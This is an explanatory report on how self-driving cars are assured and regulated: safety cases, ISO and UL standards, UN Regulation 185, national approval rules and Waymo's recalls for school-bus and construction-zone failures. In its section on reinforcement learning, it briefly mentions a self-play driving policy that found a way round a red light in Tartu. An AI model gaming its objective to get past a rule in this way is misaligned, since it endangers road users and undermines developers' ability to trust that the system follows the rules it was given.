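The developer aims to shrink both unsafe areas. For the known one, the developer looks for triggering conditions, which are features of a scene that expose a weakness. For example, the specification might count a row of cones as a barrier only if the gaps are under 10 metres, while the local road crew leaves gaps of 15 metres. This is an insufficiency of specification, which the developer can fix by changing the rule. Failing to detect the fallen cones is an insufficiency of performance, which more training on fallen cones may fix. The developer could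 also exclude lane closures at night from the operational design domain, but this works only if the car receives word of a closure in time to avoid it.

To shrink the unknown area, the developer has to search for dangerous arrangements of cones. The developer might vary the cones in simulation, drive past real roadworks and study the fleet's logs. Each dangerous arrangement found this way moves into the known area, where somebody can work on it, but searching can't prove that the unknown area is empty.

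The developer then estimates the remaining risk. Suppose the car meets a coned-off lane every 1,000 km, one closure in 200 has fallen cones, and the car enters the closed lane in 2% of those cases. The rate is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{200} \times 0.02 = 10^{-7}\ \text{per km},$$

or once in 10 million km. Whether this is acceptable depends on a criterion that the developer has to choose and justify. Abbaspour and colleagues use an illustrative target of no more than one undesired event per million km, and this car would be ten times better than that. But a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would still enter a closed lane about every 11 days.

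### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a car "has been developed to achieve safety" for a given feature in a given environment. Each claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stays out of closed lanes". The evidence for that claim might be 20,000 simulated lane closures. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, including why the simulated closures are enough like real ones.

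A short safety case might start with the claim that the car creates no unreasonable risk at coned-off lanes on city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h. Four smaller claims could support this one. The figures in this example are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the closure in time | It detected the first cone from at least 60 metres away in 99.9% of recordings | The recordings contain few fallen or dirty cones |
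| It stays out of the closed lane | It never entered one in 20,000 simulated closures | Simulated crews always place the cones correctly |
| If unsure, it stops and gets reliable help | Remote staff answered 98% of practice questions correctly | Staff may misread a real scene, or the mobile network may fail |
| Fewer than one closure in 200 has fallen cones | Six months of logs from Phoenix | Another city may have more storms |

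The 20,000 successes in the second row show, with 95% confidence, that the car enters fewer than one in about 6,700 closed lanes in the simulator. They don't establish that rate for real roads.

The argument can also fail when all four claims are true. Suppose a lorry has broken down in the open lane, and a worker moves two cones and waves the traffic through the closed one. The car stays put, with an ambulance stuck behind it, because the safety case assumes that keeping out of the closed lane is always safe. More evidence for the four claims would not reveal this problem, because the developer left the situation out of the argument.

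UL 4600 is designed to catch omissions of this kind. The American safety organisation UL released it in April 2020, and a third edition followed in 2023. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, led the original drafting. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) notes that UL wrote it for Levels 4 and 5, where there is no human driver to fall back on. The standard sets out the topics that a safety case has to address, with long lists of prompts about hazards that developers may forget, but it doesn't prescribe a design or test. The developer has to deal with each relevant hazard or explain why it doesn't apply. A prompt about people directing traffic, for example, could lead the developer to consider the worker with the cones. The prompts can't help with hazards that nobody has listed, but they should cover more than one team would remember because they draw on many projects.

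UL 4600 also asks for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. The fourth claim in the table implies that no more than about five in every 1,000 closures have fallen cones. If the fleet records 15 in its first 1,000 closures in a new city, the claim is almost certainly false there, because if it were true, chance would produce 15 or more less than once in 4,000 times. The company learns this before anyone is hurt, as long as the car recognises fallen cones well enough to count them.

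### Networks, scenarios and other road users

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI, mainly machine learning. It covers safety requirements for the AI, data quality, testing, error analysis and monitoring after deployment.

Abbaspour and colleagues give example requirements for software that checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain. The software must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one wrong result in ten hours. It must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If this falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within a tenth of a second.

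The first two limits, a 99% success rate and one error in ten hours, are very different. If the software produces a result five times a second, it produces 180,000 in ten hours, and a 99% success rate would allow 1,800 of them to be errors. Even the stricter limit doesn't directly give a crash rate. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. To meet the target of one undesired event per million km, the developer would still have to show that no more than one error in a thousand leads to such an event.

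*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that the developer has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI. The paper argues that the older standards don't provide this breakdown for Level 3 systems.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the remedies in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for cars that use large language models. One problem is delay. Another is that the model's behaviour may not reflect the values its developers intended, a subject ISO/PAS 8800 covers in only a few short sections. A carmaker may also depend on another company for the model and have little control over how that company trained it.

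ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), describes how to use scenarios to evaluate safety during development. The developer considers dangers that affect what the car perceives, what the surrounding traffic does and how the car moves. The standard leaves out misuse and applies only to limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover the city streets where most robotaxis work, or the cones in this example.

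*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes IEEE 2846, a standard from an American engineering association, as formalising the assumptions that safety models use about other road users, including their reasonably foreseeable behaviour. The following-distance rule, for example, needs an assumption about how hard the car in front might brake. At the roadworks, a developer would have to state whether they assume that a worker might step out from behind the cones. If so, the car has to pass slowly enough to stop in time. With a response time of half a second and hard braking, it needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but less than 5 metres from 20 km/h. If the developer assumes that workers always stay behind the cones, the car can pass much faster. The standard makes developers state such assumptions but doesn't fix the values.

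ISO/TS 5083 has the widest scope. It covers the design, testing and operation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems, including risk criteria, field monitoring and the handling of crashes. But it exempts any system that was already in service or under development when ISO published it in April 2025. Its scope statement doesn't specify how much a developer can change an exempt system before it counts as a new one.

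Several of these documents will change soon.

| Document | Subject | Edition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronic faults | 2018 | Engineers still cited this edition in 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Misjudgements without a fault | First, 2022 | To be revised, since October 2025 |
| UL 4600 | Contents of a safety case | Third, 2023 | In use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | First, 2024 | To be revised, since February 2026 |
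| ISO 34502 | Scenario-based evaluation | First, 2022 | Current |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of the whole ADS | First, 2025 | To be revised, since December 2025 |
| IEEE 2846 | Assumptions about road users | 2022 | Engineers still cited this edition in 2026 |

"To be revised" means that ISO has decided to update a document. The existing edition remains valid until a new one replaces it.

### Learning after release

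ISO/PAS 8800 allows a system to change after release, subject to checks. One clause covers re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the developer must get any modified AI system re-approved before it returns to operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the same document as including continuous learning from real-world data. The two accounts are compatible if the learning happens at the company, as it does in Waymo's outer loop.

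The approval rule is much harder to reconcile with a car that adjusts its own network. The Twizy changed its policy after every attempt, so it would have needed a new approval every few minutes. If a thousand taxis each updated themselves once a day, the company would soon have a thousand different networks and need a thousand approvals a day. The rule makes this kind of learning impractical, without banning it, unless somebody automates the approval, and the automated check would then need its own safety case.

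It is less clear how much a developer must retest after retraining a network. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that fine-tuning changes a network's behaviour and so makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. On that view, a company that retrained its cars to brake less for cardboard would also have to repeat its tests on fire hoses and fallen cones.

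ISO/TS 5083 also covers change management during operation. *Governable Individuals* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, cites ISO 24089, a separate standard for engineering vehicle software updates.

### Safety during training

The standards say much less about the danger of training itself. A note in ISO/TS 5083 calls safety during development "a key consideration" but says the document doesn't cover it. ISO counts design, verification and validation as development, so the note excludes road testing as well as training. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to systems in series-production vehicles, so they don't cover a research car like the Twizy.

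The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists "training safety measures" in an annex, including adding varied examples to the data and making the network's confidence more accurate. These measures are meant to produce a safer network, and none of them limits what a car may do while it learns.

The document is also a poor fit for reinforcement learning. Its section on deriving detailed requirements and its model safety argument are both about supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Abbaspour and colleagues report that its data section applies to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning, a list that omits reinforcement learning. A developer could still apply the general principles. But a policy trained by self-play gets most of its experience from the simulator and the reward function, so a review of recorded data would miss faults like the way round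 the red light in Tartu.

The ISO documents set no limit on how often a car may endanger somebody while it is learning. This gap matters more directly when the car explores on a real street than when it trains in simulation, where the main concern is what the finished policy may do. SAE publishes separate guidance, J3018, for testing prototypes on roads with a safety driver, and local law still applies.

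### No pass mark

Critics object that standards like these regulate a process but don't set a maximum crash rate, so a developer can follow every step and still release a car that crashes too often. The developer also chooses the scenarios, runs the simulations and writes the argument, so it has many chances to favour its own product without being dishonest. In the cone example, it could test thousands of neat closures and very few messy ones.

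The criterion developers choose for acceptable risk can make a large difference. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that developers use under ISO 21448. One requires the new system to be at least as safe as the old one, another requires its benefits to outweigh its new risks, and a third requires its risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. The fourth, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population. A version from European railway engineering allows one death a year per 100,000 people exposed.

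For somebody who rides 5,000 km a year, that is about 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the American rate in the RAND calculation. For somebody who rides 1,000 km, it is 1.6, above that rate. The same car could therefore pass or fail depending on which principle the developer chose and how far it expected people to ride each year.

ISO says in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that it is impossible to set detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses in vehicles and the technology is changing so quickly. The document therefore offers principles for building a safety argument specific to each project. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment of the safety case, which partly addresses the complaint that developers judge their own work.

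ISO's reply is convincing for a document that covers everything from engine controllers to robotaxis, but less so for robotaxis alone. A regulator could set one limit for all robotaxi companies instead of leaving each to choose its own. Such a limit would still be hard to check before release, because fatal crashes are too rare for developers to measure their rate by test driving. Developers would therefore still have to rely partly on arguments and simulations.

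## What do governments require before and after cars reach the road?

Governments differ most in when they intervene. In the United States, a company can sell a driverless car without federal approval of its driving software, and the federal regulator acts mainly after something goes wrong. California, however, requires a separate permit for each stage of testing and service. Britain, China and the European Union require approval before cars reach the road. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which rely mainly on a safety case and monitoring instead of a fixed driving test.

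### One set of rules under two treaties

The forum adopted the rules twice because countries belong to different treaties on vehicle standards. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, states that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, and that thirteen countries voted for the 1998 version.

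Under the 1958 agreement, a national authority examines a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept the result. If Germany approves a robotaxi, Japan can't require a second technical approval, although a Japanese city could still refuse to license the taxi service. The 1998 agreement doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Covington, calls that agreement's regulations "non-binding templates" that each country may turn into domestic rules.

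The 1998 version still puts some pressure on members to act. Each member is expected to begin adopting some or all of a new regulation, or give the forum a written reason why it can't, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Canada will have to write its own rules within the next few years, according to Vorano's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

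Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified members of it on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. A country can accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date.

### Evidence instead of a fixed test

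Both versions cover Level 3 systems and above. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what a manufacturer must provide: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release. A safety management system is the company's procedures for finding hazards, deciding who deals with them and learning from incidents.

These duties would all apply to a fire hose lying across a street. Someone following the company's procedures should think of hoses, the safety case should explain how the car handles them, and test results should support the explanation. The authority audits the company's list of scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) also covers confirmatory tests and ways to judge whether a simulation is credible.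 If a car in service drives over a hose, the company's monitoring should detect it, and the company may have to report it.

An older UN rule shows what a fixed test looks like. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 cars that keep to their lane on motorways. The text published by Lexploria requires a car at 60 km/h to stay at least 26.7 metres behind the one in front. The regulation also specifies which cut-ins the car must survive. If the other car keeps its speed and its movement was visible early enough, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact, in seconds, is more than

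$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35,$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed at which the gap is closing, in metres per second. The fraction is the time the car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for its response. With a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. An inspector can set this up on a test track and see whether the car passes.

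Such a formula would be much harder to write for a worker waving traffic past a broken-down lorry. For situations its numbers don't cover, even Regulation 157 uses the general standard of what a competent and careful human driver could do. Regulation 185 relies on that standard far more. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the new rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria.

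### How good is a competent and careful driver?

Whether a car passes can depend on which human driver it is compared with. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars, 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who takes 0.75 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 22 metres to stop, and hits the child at about 23 km/h. A manufacturer could argue that its car is good enough if it hits the child no faster than that. But a careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h because of the parked cars, and could then have stopped in about 11 metres.

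The UN's draft guidance allows both kinds of reasoning. A British proposal of May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes approaches that use a reference driver from those based on behaviour. Under a later version of the guidance, no approach is presumed better, and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard. The guidance probably won't be final when the regulation takes effect, because the forum doesn't plan to adopt the guidance until March 2027.

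The UN standard uses a competent and careful driver as its benchmark. Such a driver should be safer than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. A manufacturer whose cars match the average death rate therefore hasn't necessarily met the standard, and nobody publishes a crash rate for careful drivers that could be used for comparison.

Other gaps appeared soon after the vote. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Another British paper raised the question of how a car should perform when the remote support it expects isn't available, as happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco. The drafting group also postponed the question of a car that stops where it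 contributes to a collision.

Monitoring may find some problems before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of human driving. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.88 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An authority could watch for cars that follow too closely instead of waiting for collisions. But this would do little to detect a failure like Cruise's, where the person in danger was underneath the car.

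Recorded data would help more in that case. An amendment proposed in May 2026 would require cars to store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. A recording centred on the first impact in San Francisco would have shown the Cruise car starting to pull over 1.8 seconds after the impact, but would have ended before the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds.

### Cars that change after approval

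UN experts expect the software in a car to stay fixed between approvals. According to a paper for the forum's group on artificial intelligence, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which needs new validation and assessment and a controlled update under a separate regulation, No. 156. The Twizy would not fit this description. But the paper only describes how regulated systems work and does not legally ban learning in the field.

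Regulation 185 doesn't appear to settle how far a car may adjust itself. The drafting group's list of unfinished work includes "software parameter adaptation", which might cover settings that change as a car is used, such as how hard it brakes on worn tyres. The list also includes the threshold at which an update counts as a significant change. The group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

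Freezing software before release has had support for years. At a 2022 meeting, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' representative agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if it is relevant to type approval. An industry paper the following year argued that existing UN rules still worked for machine learning. An expert praised the paper's approach of testing software, freezing it and then deploying it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023).

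A Dutch proposal of October 2026 would loosen this. The authority would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, and the company would not need a new approval for each updated model. If the company found that its cars brake too late for children in raincoats, it could release the corrected network as soon as its own tests were complete. But a change with an unnoticed side effect, like the one for cardboard, could reach the road just as quickly. The proposal therefore relies heavily on the company's own tests.

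Japan has raised a different concern about "end-to-end" systems, where one AI model does everything from interpreting sensor data to choosing the car's actions. An investigator may be unable to reproduce such a model's mistake or trace its cause. Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the main problems before deciding whether these systems need separate rules.

### Who approves the car, and what happens after a failure

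The UN rules leave each country to decide who may operate a driverless car and how to respond when one fails.

| Place | Who approves | Main evidence | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal approval of the driving software | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle's equipment and crash protection | Crash reports, investigation and recall |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles, and the utilities commission for passenger services | Test miles, a safety case and emergency plans | Limits on service, or loss of the permit |
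| Britain | Transport secretary | Proof that the car drives itself safely and legally | Fines, and changes to or loss of authorisation |
| China | Industry ministry for the vehicle, and local authorities for road trials | National standard with set test scenarios | Recall, or suspension of the trial |
| EU | National approval authorities | Tests, safety documents and an audit of safety management | Recall, or withdrawal of approval |

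### The United States

Federal standards include fixed tests for equipment such as brakes and lights, and for protection in a crash, but no test of whether software can drive. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards. An ordinary car fitted with an automated driving system can therefore meet every standard without anyone in the federal government having examined how it drives. Inside Global Tech reports that, as of May 2026, there was no federal safety rule for automated driving.

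A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption because some standards assume a human driver. Such an exemption normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA granted one to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, according to *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026) from AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle agencies.

NHTSA therefore relies heavily on information from cars already on the road. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes involving an ADS. Under the June 2025 version of the order, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including fatal ones. NHTSA can then open an investigation and demand data. If it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, it can order a recall, though companies usually start one themselves first. For an ADS, a recall is often a software update that the company sends to its own fleet, as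 Waymo has done several times.

Recalls work best for a fault that repeats. A car could handle a thousand kinds of rare situation badly and still seldom fail in the same way twice. Investigators would see crashes that looked unrelated and might struggle to identify one defect. The system also depends on honest reports. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 because its reports on a San Francisco crash had left out that the car dragged a woman.

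The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which a House subcommittee advanced in February, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. In June, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) described legislative momentum but no new law. NHTSA is also working on guidance. In July it asked for comments by 31 July 2027 on topics including remote assistance, roadworks and behaviour after a crash. The guidance will be voluntary, so it won't require a company to stop a car after a crash like the one in San Francisco.

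### California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing with a safety driver, for driverless testing and for public use. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Because companies need a DMV permit to operate, the DMV can act without first proving a defect. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the San Francisco crash, about two weeks before Cruise filed its recall. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers.

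Suspension is a blunt response to many failures. Under its April 2026 rules, the DMV can instead restrict a fleet's size, where the cars drive, their speed or the weather they operate in. It had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023. If a fault occurs only in rain, halving the fleet would halve the crashes from that fault, while keeping the cars off wet roads could prevent them all. Restrictions are less useful when nobody understands why the car failed.

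The rules also cover traffic offences and emergencies. Police who stop a driverless car have nobody to fine, so they can now send the manufacturer a notice of the violation, which the DMV can take into account. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to do so. This would be hard in a power cut like San Francisco's.

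### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car needs authorisation from the transport secretary before the Act's new rules apply to it. The car must be able to drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must set safety principles intended to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the cars.

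A company takes responsibility for how each authorised car drives. If the car breaks a traffic law while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally not liable, but may still have to take over when the car signals. A service with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator. After a failure, the government can fine the company, require changes, or suspend its authorisation. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to find their causes, without assigning blame. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information, with longer sentences if a death or serious injury results.

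Most of this depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it would bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. It also said it would allow small passenger services to start from spring 2026 under a separate permit. That permit lasts up to five years, and a taxi-like service also needs the local licensing authority's consent.

### China and the European Union

China's national standard would build on the UN rules with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a German-language article on a Chinese government website, says the standard also introduces standardised test scenarios.

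China published the standard, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If the driver of a Level 3 car doesn't take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes stopping at the roadside unsafe. Similar rules apply to Level 4 cars. The standard is more definite than the UN text, for which members are still discussing how to describe acceptable stopping places. But distinguishing between the roadside and the lane only helps if the car correctly identifies its lane, which Cruise's car failed to do.

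The EU has had its own approval rules since 2022. According to a recital published by EUR-Lex, they apply only to fully automated vehicles, and so exclude Level 3 cars. They require both tests and documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system, which would then cover Level 3 cars.

Unlike the UN text, the EU rules include a numerical target. An annex gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. At an average of 50 km/h, this is one death per 310 million miles, or about 0.32 per 100 million, less than a third of the American rate in the RAND calculation. To show with 95% confidence that its cars meet the target, using driving alone, a company would need 30 million hours without a death. This would take a thousand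 cars, each driving ten hours a day, more than eight years.

### Tests on public roads

Approval rules mostly apply to finished cars. Separate national or local rules govern prototypes, and these rules deal most directly with trials that might injure someone.

| Place | Test with a safety driver | Driverless test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal permit; states set the conditions | Also left to the states |
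| California | Permit, insurance and a trained driver who can take over at once | Separate permit, at least 50,000 earlier test miles for a car, a remote link and plans for emergency services |
| Britain | No special permit if a driver or remote operator can take control and the car is insured and roadworthy | Passenger services can apply for a special permit |
| China | Local approval after tests on a closed course | Local approval, usually after removing the safety driver in stages |

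Meeting California's mileage requirement is weak evidence that a car is safe. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the company can be 95% confident only that it crashes less than once every 16,700 miles, while human drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. Testing may reveal that a prototype can't handle the local streets, but the required miles are too few to show that the car can drive without a safety driver as safely as a person drives.

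China's 2021 national rules include a similar step for trials that carry passengers or goods. A car must first complete 240 hours or 1,000 km of tests in the area without breaking a traffic law or causing a crash. By the same calculation, 1,000 km without causing a crash shows only that the car causes fewer than one crash per 330 km or so. Regulators must therefore rely on the closed-course tests, the safety driver and the ability to stop the trial.

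In Britain, the operator can be outside the vehicle as long as they can take control in time. Unlike Waymo's remote assistance staff, this operator drives the car, so even a one-second video delay could be dangerous at 50 km/h. Remote operation is therefore much easier to justify for a slow delivery vehicle than for a car in fast traffic.

These test rules mainly cover the driver, the vehicle, the insurance and the place, and put few limits on how the software chooses its actions. A company with a permit could in principle let a car explore as the Twizy did, if the safety driver could correct its mistakes in time and the car obeyed the other conditions. Exploration by a driverless prototype would be far harder to justify, because the company would have to explain in advance why no exploratory action would endanger anyone.

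### Flexible approval or fixed tests?

Supporters of the UN approach argue that one set of tests can't suit every vehicle. A slow shuttle on a campus and a lorry on a motorway face different dangers, and one may use lidar while the other relies on cameras. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed rules that favour no particular technology or use. The law firm Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* argues that this approach supports innovation while keeping a high level of safety. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP that they were "not a compromise on safety".

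The best argument for flexibility is that a developer can prepare for a published test. If every car faces the same 12-metre cut-in, a company can train on it repeatedly, and passing will reveal little about how the car handles a different one. An auditor who can ask about fire hoses, fallen cones and missing remote staff has a better chance of finding a weakness. Fixed numbers also depend on assumptions about traffic. At 60 km/h, the Mobileye formula requires a gap of 33 metres under the assumptions used earlier, but only 19 if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s². Regulation 157's 26.7 metres is too short under the first set of assumptions and longer than necessary under the second.

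Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American alliance of insurers and consumer groups, wants the government to set minimum performance standards, including a "vision test" that checks whether a driverless car can detect and respond to other road users and traffic signals. It argues that nobody would give a person a driving licence because of a well-written argument that they drive carefully. A public test also lets outsiders compare companies, whereas a safety case, a company's written argument that its car is safe, may contain commercial secrets and depend on the reader's judgement.

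A fixed test with enough trials can reliably exclude a very bad car, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a good car from an excellent one. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of passing 20 trials in a row, and about a 0.5% chance of passing 50. A car that fails once in 10,000 trials will almost always pass either test, as will a car that fails even less often.

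The two approaches can work together, and China's standard already combines set scenarios with the broader UN method. An authority could require every robotaxi to pass basic tests for pedestrians, red lights and school buses, and leave rarer dangers to the safety case. It could also choose the exact speeds, distances and lighting on the day of the test, which would make it harder for a company to train its car to pass without improving its driving in general.

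## How have robotaxis handled rare situations in service?

Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly mishandled a few kinds of unusual situation. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed five safety recalls for its driving software. Its cars made similar mistakes around school buses and in freeway construction zones even after updates meant to prevent them.

| Problem | Recall filed | Cars | Repair | What happened next |
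|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, finished in November 2025 | More violations, and a federal inquiry into the repair |
| Driving into flood water | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | Waymo said by October that it had fixed the problem |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update, finished in June | More incursions in the autumn |
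| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Temporary limits, with a final repair still in development | Waymo's driverless cars are off all freeways |
| Moving off against an officer's signal | November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, finished in November | Too recent to judge |

The 4,488 cars in the last two recalls were Waymo's whole driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Manufacturers fill in NHTSA's recall report form themselves, so the causes given in these reports are Waymo's own diagnosis.

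### School buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an inquiry in October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

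Atlanta's school district knew of six such cases by early December, and the Austin district, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 by 20 November. In one Austin case, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted by Government Technology.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Before the trouble started, its software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and it would drive on to get out of the way.

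This is a documented case in which a new release was an unsafe trial action. The release changed predictions in general, and its effect at school buses came from an existing feature. An engineer who reviewed only the change or only the feature could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo linked 12 police citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about a century to cover that distance. The rate of violations was higher than the rate of citations, because some violations led to no citation, including the first one that Waymo later traced to the fault, also on 22 September.

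Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in school-bus incidents. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. That may not be a demanding standard, since five human drivers passed the same bus that a Waymo passed in Austin on 12 January 2026.

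The Austin district reported five more violations to NHTSA in November. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but the district's count kept rising after the whole fleet had it. The count reached 20 by 1 December and 23 by late January, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) and Education Week (2026). The violation on 12 January followed a remote worker's wrong answer. Another, two days later, involved a bus on a route for children with special needs, according to the NTSB. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) describes one more on 25 March, which happened while children were boarding.

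A likely explanation is that the same visible mistake had several causes. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault it repaired, while the Austin district alone counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the other violations may have come from faults the update didn't address, such as a wrong answer from remote assistance. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had already requested the criteria that the software and the remote staff use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus.

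The repair may also have been incomplete in a way that testing didn't reveal. Suppose a repaired car still illegally passes one stopped bus in 200. A test with 100 simulated buses would have about a 61% chance of showing no failures, but a fleet that meets 2,000 stopped buses a week would pass about ten of them. Waymo's recall report mentions "successful validation" of the update but doesn't describe the tests. They probably included simulation, because Waymo says it normally runs new software versions through its Simulator before release.

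The Austin district made a much simpler request, that Waymo stay off the roads in its area while children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so. According to the district, Waymo refused. When asked about the federal inquiry, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record, including far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. If that record is accurate, passengers who switched to ordinary taxis during such a pause might have been in more danger. But the pause would have lasted only a few hours a day and covered the situation in which Waymo knew its cars were breaking the law near children.

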